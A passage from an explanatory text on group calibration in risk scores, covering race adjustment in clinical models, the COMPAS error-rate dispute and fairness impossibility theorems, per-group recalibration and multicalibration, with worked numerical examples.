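for every input x, where y is the outcome and s is the score. If x is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the group's scores must add up to its actual number of events in the training data. This makes the group's average score correct. It doesn't make the score correct at each level of risk, which would need a more flexible model.

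Liu and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, which has 14 facts about each of 48,842 people. They used logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then drew a calibration curve for each gender and race. The curves were close together when the inputs included gender and race. Leaving those out made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the scores. Results were similar for groups based on age, education, type of employer or working hours, and for combinations of race and gender.

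However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equal calibration, especially for small groups, whose intervals are wide. A second experiment supports the theory more directly. As the researchers added training data, the loss fell and the score became closer to sufficient. For race, the remaining gap approached zero. Removing inputs or penalising large weights more heavily raised the loss and made the score less close to sufficient.

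Ordinary training should therefore come close to group calibration with enough data, a flexible enough model, and inputs that roughly identify the group. The third condition matters only if the groups differ in risk when their other inputs are the same.

A model can be calibrated within each group and still predict poorly, for example by giving every member of a group that group's base rate. Group calibration also doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups, which are a separate requirement.

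### Missing group information

Diabetes risk models fail the third condition. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, by Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, estimates diabetes risk from age and body mass index (BMI), using data on about 18,000 adults from an American health survey. Overall, about 1% of people with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, but about 2% of Asian people with that predicted risk had it. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. Just under 1.5% of White people with a predicted risk of 2% had diabetes.

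Adding ten more inputs, including waist size, income and whether close relatives had diabetes, did not remove these errors, but adding race and ethnicity to age and BMI brought every group's curve close to the diagonal. So the missing information was specific to the group, or at least the other inputs could not replace it.

The limit from Liu and colleagues does little to rule out errors of this size. Predicting 1% for people whose actual risk is 2% understates their risk by half, but adds almost nothing to the Brier score. For a group that makes up 6% of the population, the limit guarantees a gap below 1 percentage point only if the excess loss is below 0.06 × 0.01², or 0.000006.

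American guidelines suggest screening people whose risk is above about 1.5%. An Asian person with a predicted risk of 1% under the race-blind model would therefore not be recommended for screening, even though their actual risk is about 2%. Yet Coots and colleagues found that the recommendation was the same whether or not the model included race for 84% of Asian people, 93% of White people, 96% of Hispanic people and 97% of Black people.

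The people whose recommendations changed also had little to gain or lose, because their risk was close to the threshold. Coots and colleagues assume that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of screening one person, which they put at $100. For someone with a 2% risk, the expected benefit of screening is 0.02 × 70 × $100, or $140, so missing the test means a net loss of $40. The average gain from including race was about $1.50 per person overall and $7.77 among Asian people.

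Coots and colleagues conclude that this benefit may be too small to justify using race if there are good reasons to avoid it, such as a loss of trust in medicine. However, this result assumes that everyone who would benefit from screening is screened. If there were only enough tests for the half of Americans at highest risk, the threshold would be about 6%, and people just below it would have much more to gain from a test. The benefit of including race would then be about ten times larger for racial minorities.

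### Inputs of unequal quality

Even when a model has the same inputs for everyone, an input may be more informative for one group than another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this with family history of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States (69% Black, 31% White).

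Black participants had a slightly higher ten-year rate of colorectal cancer than White participants (1.5%, compared with 1.3%). Yet they were less likely to report a close relative with the disease (5.9%, compared with 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know". A reported family history was also much less informative for them. It multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants and by 0.98, practically no change, for Black participants.

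The researchers then compared a race-blind algorithm with one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The numbers below are odds of cancer relative to otherwise similar people to whom the same algorithm gave a 1.

| Algorithm and participants | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, everyone | 1 | 1.26 |
| Race-adjusted, White | 1 | 1.80 |
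| Race-adjusted, Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-blind algorithm uses a compromise value of 1.26 for both groups, which is too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also treats having no known family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups. Overall, it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The race-adjusted algorithm was better calibrated for both.

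AUROC showed little of this improvement. It rose only from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. The rise among Black participants was small because multiplying all their odds by 1.38 leaves them in the same order. Race adjustment changes the order within the group mainly through the few who reported a family history. The AUROC for everyone rose a little more, from 0.606 to 0.613, because it also includes pairs of one Black and one White participant, but this increase was not quite statistically significant.

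The adjustment had a much larger effect on who counted as high-risk. If doctors flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged would be Black under the race-blind algorithm and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one.

Poor records are probably not the whole explanation. Suppose a true family history raises the risk of cancer from 1% to 2%, a tenth of people have one, and records miss half of these at random. Out of 1,000 people, 950 have no recorded family history, though 50 of them actually have one. The average risk among the 950 is (900 × 1% + 50 × 2%) / 950, or 1.05%. People with a recorded family history still have a risk of 2%, so a recorded history is almost as informative as it would be if the records were complete. Random omissions alone would therefore not eliminate its effect. False reports or other differences between the groups must also play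 a part, and Zink and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Other likely causes of the factor of 1.38 include differences in screening and access to care. So the study is good evidence that a race-blind algorithm can be miscalibrated by race, but weaker evidence about how much of the error comes from the quality of family histories.

### An outcome that measures the wrong thing

Sometimes a model is calibrated for every group, but only for the outcome in its training data. If that outcome is a poor substitute for what the model's users care about, the scores can still mislead them about one group.

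In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. But costs depend on access to care as well as on need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White people are more likely to seek treatment, so they incur higher costs than equally sick members of racial minorities.

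An invented example shows how a score can be calibrated for costs but not for illness. Suppose 60% of seriously ill White patients and 40% of seriously ill Black patients have high costs, and no other patients do. Take 100 patients from each group with a score of 0.30.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 0.30 | 100 | 100 |
| High costs | 30 | 30 |
| Seriously ill | 50 | 75 |

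Both groups' calibration curves lie exactly on the diagonal if the event is high costs, so a calibration test that used the cost data would show no miscalibration. If the event is serious illness, both curves lie above the diagonal, and the curve for Black patients is much further above it.

Adding race to the inputs would make this problem worse. Of two patients who each have a 75% chance of being seriously ill, the White patient has a 45% chance of high costs and the Black patient has a 30% chance. A model that uses race and predicts costs correctly would score the White patient higher, while a race-blind model might give them the same score. So adding race can improve calibration when the recorded outcome is sound, as with diabetes, but can move scores further from actual need when the outcome is biased.

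A more direct solution is to change the outcome the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an algorithm that predicted a combination of costs and chronic illness and reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

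### Better ranking, worse probabilities

Comparing AUROC across groups can't reveal these errors, because AUROC doesn't change when every score in a group is too high or too low by the same factor. The comparison can also make a model look best for the group whose probabilities are worst, because AUROC depends partly on how much risk varies within a group, and people with very different risks are easier to rank.

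In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined the APACHE IV scoring system's predictions of death in hospital, using the public part of eICU, a database of intensive care patients. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for White patients. But the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for White patients.

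Flores and colleagues compared the two effects by the quality of decisions based on the scores, averaged over a range of base rates. They recalibrated the scores within each group and counted the resulting improvement as the harm from miscalibration. For African American patients, this harm outweighed the advantage of better discrimination. Accuracy was also misleading, since it was higher for African American patients only because the two groups had different death rates.

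These numbers illustrate the method but provide little evidence about intensive care. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. In the full database, calibration was quite good, and the differences were in the same direction but far smaller.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found a clearer contrast in a much larger study of heart disease, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. They tested race-free equations for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 361,778 patients in Northern California. They measured discrimination with the C statistic, a version of AUROC for events that occur at different times. For calibration, they divided patients into ten groups by predicted risk and fitted a straight line to the observed risks. The slope of this line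 is a different measure from the logistic calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that predicted risks are too high, and a slope above 1 means that they are too low.

| Patients | C statistic | Slope | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.84 | too high |
| Hispanic | 0.80 | 1.02 | about right |
| White | 0.79 | 1.18 | too low |
| Black | 0.77 | 1.16 | too low |

The equations were best at ranking Asian patients by risk, but were better calibrated for Hispanic patients. If the calibration lines pass close to the origin, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 8% for an Asian patient and 12% for a White patient. The C statistics don't show this difference. Incomplete follow-up could make observed risks look too low, but it doesn't explain the result for Asian patients, because Yan and colleagues followed them for slightly longer on average than Hispanic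 patients (8.0 years, compared with 7.7).

The category "Asian" combines groups with different calibration curves. The slope was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients, so their predicted risks were about right. It was 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.77 for Filipino patients, whose predicted risks were much too high. Correcting all Asian patients' risks with the combined slope of 0.84 would make the predictions worse for Asian Indian patients and leave them still too high for Chinese and Filipino patients.

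Skin cancer models can also appear fair when judged by AUROC. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the model that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in photographs. The competition ranked entries by AUROC, so calibration did not affect their rank. On 10,982 images, the model's AUROC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. By age, it was 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people.

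Dominique and colleagues then used a test that searches for miscalibrated groups without needing a list of them. It trains helper models to predict where the scores are too high or too low from characteristics such as age, sex and the location of the lesion. On images that the helpers did not train on, it adds up the actual errors wherever a helper predicts one. If the total is larger than chance would produce for a calibrated model, some group must be miscalibrated. To find out which characteristics mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one characteristic at a time and measured how much the total fell.

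The test found some predicted risks that were too high and others that were too low. In both cases, age was the most important characteristic apart from the score itself. The same was true on a second set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre.

This shows that the errors exist and are related to age, but not how large they are. Dominique and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero, so with enough data the test could detect even a trivial error. The model also tended to overestimate risk on the larger dataset, so this isn't an example of a model that is calibrated overall but wrong for one group.

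The evidence on skin tone is much thinner. The larger dataset doesn't record it, and the smaller one has only 22 images of type IV skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale and none of types V or VI, the darkest. Dominique and colleagues write in their discussion that the winning model ranked patients with type I skin, the lightest, significantly worse than those with type II. But their comparisons show no significant difference, and the AUROC was slightly higher for type I than for type II.

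### When removing race makes little difference

Leaving out race doesn't always harm calibration. Researchers examined this with data from REGARDS, a long-running study of stroke in Black and White Americans. Using up to ten years of follow-up on 11,638 people aged 45 to 79, they fitted three sets of equations for the risk of heart attack, stroke and death from coronary heart disease. The first had separate equations for each race, the second left out race, and the third replaced race with social factors. All three sets had almost identical C statistics.

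| Participants | Separate by race | Without race | With social factors instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Black men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| White women | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| White men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A calibration test found no significant miscalibration in any of the four groups with any set of equations. Such a test can miss moderate errors, but the result fits the theory that removing race loses very little information if people of different races have similar risks once the equations account for the other risk factors. Diabetes was different because Asian and White people of the same age and BMI had clearly different risks. REGARDS compares only Black and White participants, so it can't show whether the same problem affects estimates of Asian patients' risk of heart disease.

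The California results only partly support those from REGARDS. For all cardiovascular disease, the slopes were nearly the same for Black patients (1.16) and White patients (1.18). But for the narrower category that includes heart attacks and strokes, the slopes were 1.21 for Black patients and 1.08 for White patients, so the race-free PREVENT equations underestimated risk more for Black patients.

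This matters because doctors use predicted risk to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that switching to PREVENT from older equations, which used race, reduced eligibility most for Black patients. Adding a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area only partly offset the difference. The reduction may be appropriate, since there was already concern that the older equations overestimated risk. But if the slope of 1.21 holds elsewhere, some Black patients whose predicted risk is now just below the treatment threshold have an actual risk above it.

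## Can a score be calibrated for every group and still treat groups differently?

Yes, even if scores are perfectly calibrated for every group, decisions based on them can produce very different error rates across groups, because one group may have a larger share of people at high risk than another.

Suppose a model gives everyone in groups A and B a score of 0.2 or 0.6, and both scores are exactly calibrated in each group. Each group has 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B score 0.6. Someone then flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

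| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.6 | 500, of whom 300 have the event | 200, of whom 120 have the event |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 have the event | 800, of whom 160 have the event |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| True positive rate | 300/400 = 75% | 120/280 = 43% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.66 |

(The false positive rate and true positive rate are the false alarm rate and hit rate of the ROC curve.)

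The two groups' calibration curves are identical, with points at 0.2 and 0.6, both on the diagonal. Only the histograms underneath differ. Yet people without the event are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and people with the event are much more likely to be missed in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

This pattern became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the evidence, which came from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

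| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows, the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures and pointed to the last row, which shows that among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, similar shares of each group reoffended. Other researchers added that COMPAS was calibrated by race, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that this was approximately true.

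Scores from 1 to 10 aren't probabilities, so "calibrated" here means only that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race, a property Liu and colleagues call sufficiency.

AUROC would not have settled the argument either. ProPublica found a C statistic of 0.625 for white defendants and 0.623 for Black defendants.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together. Write p for a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the event. Then

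FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR,

where FPR and TPR are the false positive and true positive rates. To see why, take a group of N people. It has FPR · (1 − p) · N false positives and TPR · p · N true positives. The ratio of false to true positives must also equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the formula.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p). In Broward County these odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if both groups had matched COMPAS's overall PPV of 61% and true positive rate of 63%, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

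All three measures can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags nobody wrongly, apart from useless cases such as a tool that never flags anyone who reoffends. Changing the threshold doesn't help as long as the PPVs stay equal.

The exact Broward figures may be inaccurate because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the data ProPublica compiled to study reoffending within two years. The formula is algebraic, so it doesn't depend on those data.

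Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the event get the same average score in both groups.

They show that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of events. If x is the average score of people without the event and y is the average score of people with it, then

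(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y).

In the first example, x is 0.33 and y is 0.50 in group A, while x is 0.24 and y is 0.37 in group B. The two groups can have the same x and y only if their odds p/(1 − p) are equal or y is 1. If y is 1, then x is 0, so everyone with the event scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets the conditions, but that score can't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

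### The same result as a picture

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents the proof geometrically. It plots x on the horizontal axis and 1 − y on the vertical axis, so both axes measure error. Every calibrated model for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, which is 1.5 for group A and 2.57 for group B. A perfect model is at the origin, and the model that gives everyone the base rate is at the other end of the line, at (0.40, 0.60) for group A and (0.28, 0.72) for group B.

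Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at the origin, so the groups can have the same pair of errors only if prediction is perfect. If a model improves while staying calibrated, it moves down its line, reducing both errors together.

A developer might settle for equalising only one of the error rates. If neither group's predictions can be improved, this means making one group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does better than giving some randomly chosen members of that group the group's base rate instead of their own score.

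Even this fails in the first example. People without the event have an average score of 0.33 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and group B's average can't reach 0.33 because its line ends at 0.28. If a better model lowered group A's average to 0.26, the developer could match it by giving a random 44% of group B a score of 0.28. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to withholding predictions at random, especially in health care or criminal justice. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

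### Equal error rates at one threshold

The theorems leave one possibility open. A calibrated score can have equal error rates at a particular threshold, even when base rates differ.

Suppose half of older patients and a third of younger patients have an illness. In both age groups, a test is positive for 80% of people with the illness and 20% of people without it. The calibrated scores for each age group and test result are as follows.

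| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score after a positive test | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Score after a negative test | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 80% | 80% |

This contradicts neither theorem, because the PPVs differ (80% and 67%) and so do the average scores of healthy patients (0.32 and 0.22). But the match depends on the threshold, and one of 0.7 would flag no younger patients.

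*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out exactly when such scores exist for a given threshold. It also gives an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score that is calibrated and has the smallest possible gap in error rates. The algorithm could eliminate the gap on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated.

A model that ignored age would have equal error rates at every threshold, because the test works equally well in both groups. But it would not be calibrated within each age group. With equal numbers of older and younger patients, everyone with a positive test would score 0.74, which is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

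### Why a lower AUROC need not mean a worse model

In the first example, group B's AUROC is 0.66 and group A's is 0.71, although the scores are equally well calibrated for both. Group A is split evenly between people at 0.2 and people at 0.6. Most of group B is at 0.2, so more of its pairs have tied scores.

Reweighting group B shows that the different mix of scores explains the whole gap in AUROC. If we count each person with a score of 0.6 as 2.5 people and each person with a score of 0.2 as 0.625 of a person, group B has the same mix as group A, and its AUROC is also 0.71.

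Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is normal. Even with unlimited, representative data, a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform better on some groups than on others. They propose a comparison much like the reweighting above. The researcher weights the whole population so that its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then checks whether performance still differs from that group's. If it doesn't, the mix of scores explains the gap. Matching the model's inputs instead of its scores tests whether group membership adds predictive information beyond those inputs.

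They tried this on American census survey data, divided by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the gaps in performance. Input differences generally didn't explain the gaps when the task was to predict whether someone has public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

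Pfohl and colleagues warn that a bad model can pass these checks. Swapping the scores 0.2 and 0.6 throughout the first example would ruin the predictions for both groups, but the groups would still show no difference after their scores were matched.

Real gaps between groups are hard to interpret, as a recent medical model shows. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will need intensive care or die within a week. The paper reports PRISM's results by age, with all the questions pooled.

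| Age | Event rate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 27% | 0.928 | 0.096 |
| 40–54 | 42% | 0.924 | 0.115 |
| 55–69 | 52% | 0.897 | 0.138 |
| 70–84 | 57% | 0.887 | 0.136 |
| 85 and over | 60% | 0.868 | 0.173 |

As the event rate rises, AUROC falls and ECE tends to rise. A higher event rate can't lower AUROC by itself, but older patients may be harder to tell apart if even those without a given event are often seriously ill. Shafiq and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a difference in case mix but doesn't prove there is one. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the AUROC intervals overlap for every pair of age bands except 40–54 and 85 and over.

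Case mix explains the rise in ECE less well. If a model's scores are right for a group, they remain right whether most members score high or low. But the test set included every positive case for each question and only a sample of the negatives, which changed the event rates. The ECE values therefore don't show how well calibrated PRISM would be for ordinary emergency patients of any age.

### Ranking people from different groups

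An AUROC for each group leaves out every pair of people from different groups. Those pairs matter when members of both groups compete for the same treatment, loan or place in a programme. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measure them with the cross-group AUROC, or xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a positive case from group a scores higher than a negative case from group b).

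In the first example, with ties counted as half, the four kinds of pair give these results.

| | Person without the event is from A | Person without the event is from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Person with the event is from A** | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| **Person with the event is from B** | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Ties aside, the model almost always ranks a group A member with the event above a group B member without it. But it is barely better than chance at ranking a group B member with the event above a group A member without it. The AUROC for everyone together, 0.70, is a weighted average of the four numbers, so it doesn't show this difference.

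Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data and treated not reoffending as the positive outcome. The AUROC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so the model worked slightly better for Black defendants by this measure. It worked worse for them by xAUC, which compares defendants across races. Given a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

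The scores were well calibrated for both groups, and a different algorithm designed to rank well gave almost the same results. So an xAUC gap, like a gap in false positive rates, can appear without any error in the probabilities. In the first example, the gap arises only because a larger share of group A has a score of 0.6. Miscalibration can also widen or narrow the gap, because xAUC, unlike the AUROC within a group, changes if every score in one group is too high.

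### Is calibration a good test of fairness?

The main argument for group calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, whoever uses the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

COMPAS scores are not calibrated by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended in Broward County, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 6 or more would therefore detain some women who were no more likely to reoffend than some of the men the judge released. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for women and men.

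Calibration is a weak guarantee of fair treatment, because a score can be calibrated even if it leaves out information that would help some people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. In the north of a city, half of the applicants have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. In the south, half have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 14%. If the bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, everyone in the north gets a score of 20% and everyone in the south gets 8%. These scores are calibrated overall, and also for each racial group if the groups default at the same rate within each neighbourhood. Yet the bank refuses northerners with a 5% risk and lends to southerners with a 14% risk. If most minority applicants live in the north,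 the bank refuses many of them who would have repaid.

A bank could do this deliberately, or its developers could forget to include income and credit history. The calibration curves would look the same either way. Using the missing information would fix the problem.

But better predictions don't remove differences in error rates. Liu and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictions, there is a minimum gap between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome. This minimum depends on how much the base rates differ and how unpredictable the outcome is. Ordinary training tends to produce group calibration even when calibration isn't an explicit goal, so they argue that people should accept calibration as their standard of fairness only in settings where they are comfortable with ordinary machine learning.

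Requiring equal error rates instead also has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the fairest rule is usually to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%.

Suppose the event in the first example is a new crime, and the court wants equal false positive rates. It has two simple options:

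- It could raise group B's rate to 33% by also detaining 200 people whose risk is only 20%. Of these, 160 would not have reoffended.
- It could lower group A's rate to 11% by releasing 333 people whose risk is 60%. About 200 of them would reoffend.

Both options are worse than the single threshold by the court's own valuation. The second may also harm group A itself, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

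This argument doesn't remove the burden on people who were flagged and would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculates how much this burden differs between two groups under a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. The average difference in sentence between the groups' non-reoffenders is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With COMPAS's rates and an extra 12 months, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a high rating brought help instead of punishment, the people to worry about would be those wrongly rated low.

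Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always right. Detention may do more harm in one community than in another, or a lender may not have enough money to lend to every qualified applicant. They also warn that arrests can be a biased measure of offending, much as health care costs were of illness. Police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes. If 40% of each group reoffended but police caught 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 36% and 24% instead of 40% for both.

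## Can calibration be repaired for each group without losing accuracy?

Usually it can, if the recorded outcomes are sound and every group has enough data. The simplest method is to recalibrate each group separately, for example by fitting one Platt scaling function to women's scores and another to men's.

### A separate correction for each group

The 1,000 patients who all had a score of 0.30 were tied, although the actual risk was 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Recalibrating each group changes their scores to 0.20 and 0.40, so the model now ranks the patients from group B higher.

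The pooled AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.20. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 70%, because nobody's prediction crosses the threshold. The AUROC within each group stays at 0.50, because recalibrating with a strictly increasing function keeps people in the same order within their group.

If each corrected score equals the true frequency of the outcome among people in that group with the same original score, the pooled AUROC can't fall, because the correction adds information about group membership and uses it correctly.

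In small groups, however, noise in the observed frequency can outweigh the gain from correcting a score. Suppose an analyst replaces a score s with the observed frequency among n people whose actual risk is p. The new score's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n, and the old score's squared error is (s − p)². For group A these are 0.16/n and 0.01, so the correction helps on average if it uses more than 16 people. If group A's actual risk were 0.28, the old score would be only 2 percentage points off, and the correction would need more than 504 people with that score to help on average.

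Noise can also create a false ranking. With 20 people in each group and an actual risk of 30% in both, the observed frequencies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the two groups could easily end up with scores of 0.20 and 0.40 by chance. Fitting only a calibration intercept for each group is less noisy because it uses all of the group's members, but it can't fix predictions that are too high in one part of the scale and too low in another.

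### Multicalibration

Separate recalibration also assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group. A patient may be female, Hispanic and over 65, and correcting the scores of older people can make the scores for women miscalibrated again after an earlier correction. Treating every combination as its own group avoids this, but ten yes-or-no characteristics already give 1,024 combinations.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which is approximate calibration in many groups at once, including overlapping ones. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

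|P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in g) − s| ≤ α

for every score s and every group g in the collection. Here α is the error allowed. The definition also lets the model break this rule for up to a share α of each group, since some scores will have too few people to check.

The collection can't include every possible group. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can pick out a group of people who did better than predicted, perhaps only by luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore ask for calibration in every group that a simple rule could have identified beforehand, such as the people who share a particular combination of four characteristics. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 77,520 such groups.

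Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.5 for everyone, or with an existing model's scores.
2. Divide the scale into narrow ranges. For each group and each range, compare the mean score with the observed frequency.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that group and range.
4. Repeat until no combination of group and range is too far off, ignoring combinations with very few people.

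In the following example, the four kinds of patient are equally common and all start with a score of 0.30. The groups are women, men, older patients and younger patients.

| Patients | Actual risk | Starting score | After correcting women and men | After correcting older and younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Older women | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
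| Younger men | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Older men | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Women's average risk is 0.20, so the algorithm first lowers all their scores to 0.20. Older women's scores had been correct, and this step makes them too low. Older patients with a score of 0.20 now have an observed frequency of 0.30, so a later correction raises the older women's scores back to 0.30.

The collection of groups has to include the combinations that matter, such as older women. If the risk were 0.20 for younger women and older men and 0.40 for older women and younger men, a score of 0.30 for everyone in the example would be calibrated for women, men, younger patients and older patients. The algorithm would leave the scores unchanged, even though each would be 10 percentage points away from the patient's risk.

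### Why the corrections don't cost accuracy

If the observed frequencies are right, a correction of size δ for a share β of the population lowers the mean squared distance between the scores and the actual risks by βδ². In the table, this distance falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and then to 0, even though some patients' scores temporarily get worse. The Brier score falls by the same amounts.

This is also why the algorithm must stop. If everyone starts at 0.5, the mean squared distance is at most 0.25. If each correction moves at least 1% of people by at least 0.10, it lowers the mean squared distance by at least 0.0001, so the algorithm can make at most 2,500 corrections.

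Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure accuracy by mean squared error and prove that multicalibrating a model increases this error by less than 6α. The guarantee is loose, because with α at 0.01 it allows an increase of 0.06, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad models.

In practice, the larger risk is overfitting. The algorithm checks the same data repeatedly, and each correction determines which people it checks together next, so it can start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk by restricting what the algorithm learns from the data. The algorithm submits its current average score for a group and score range, and it receives a slightly noisy estimate of the true frequency only if that average is far off.

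The corrections also have to work for new people. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a simple solution of saving every correction in a list and applying them in the same order to each new case.

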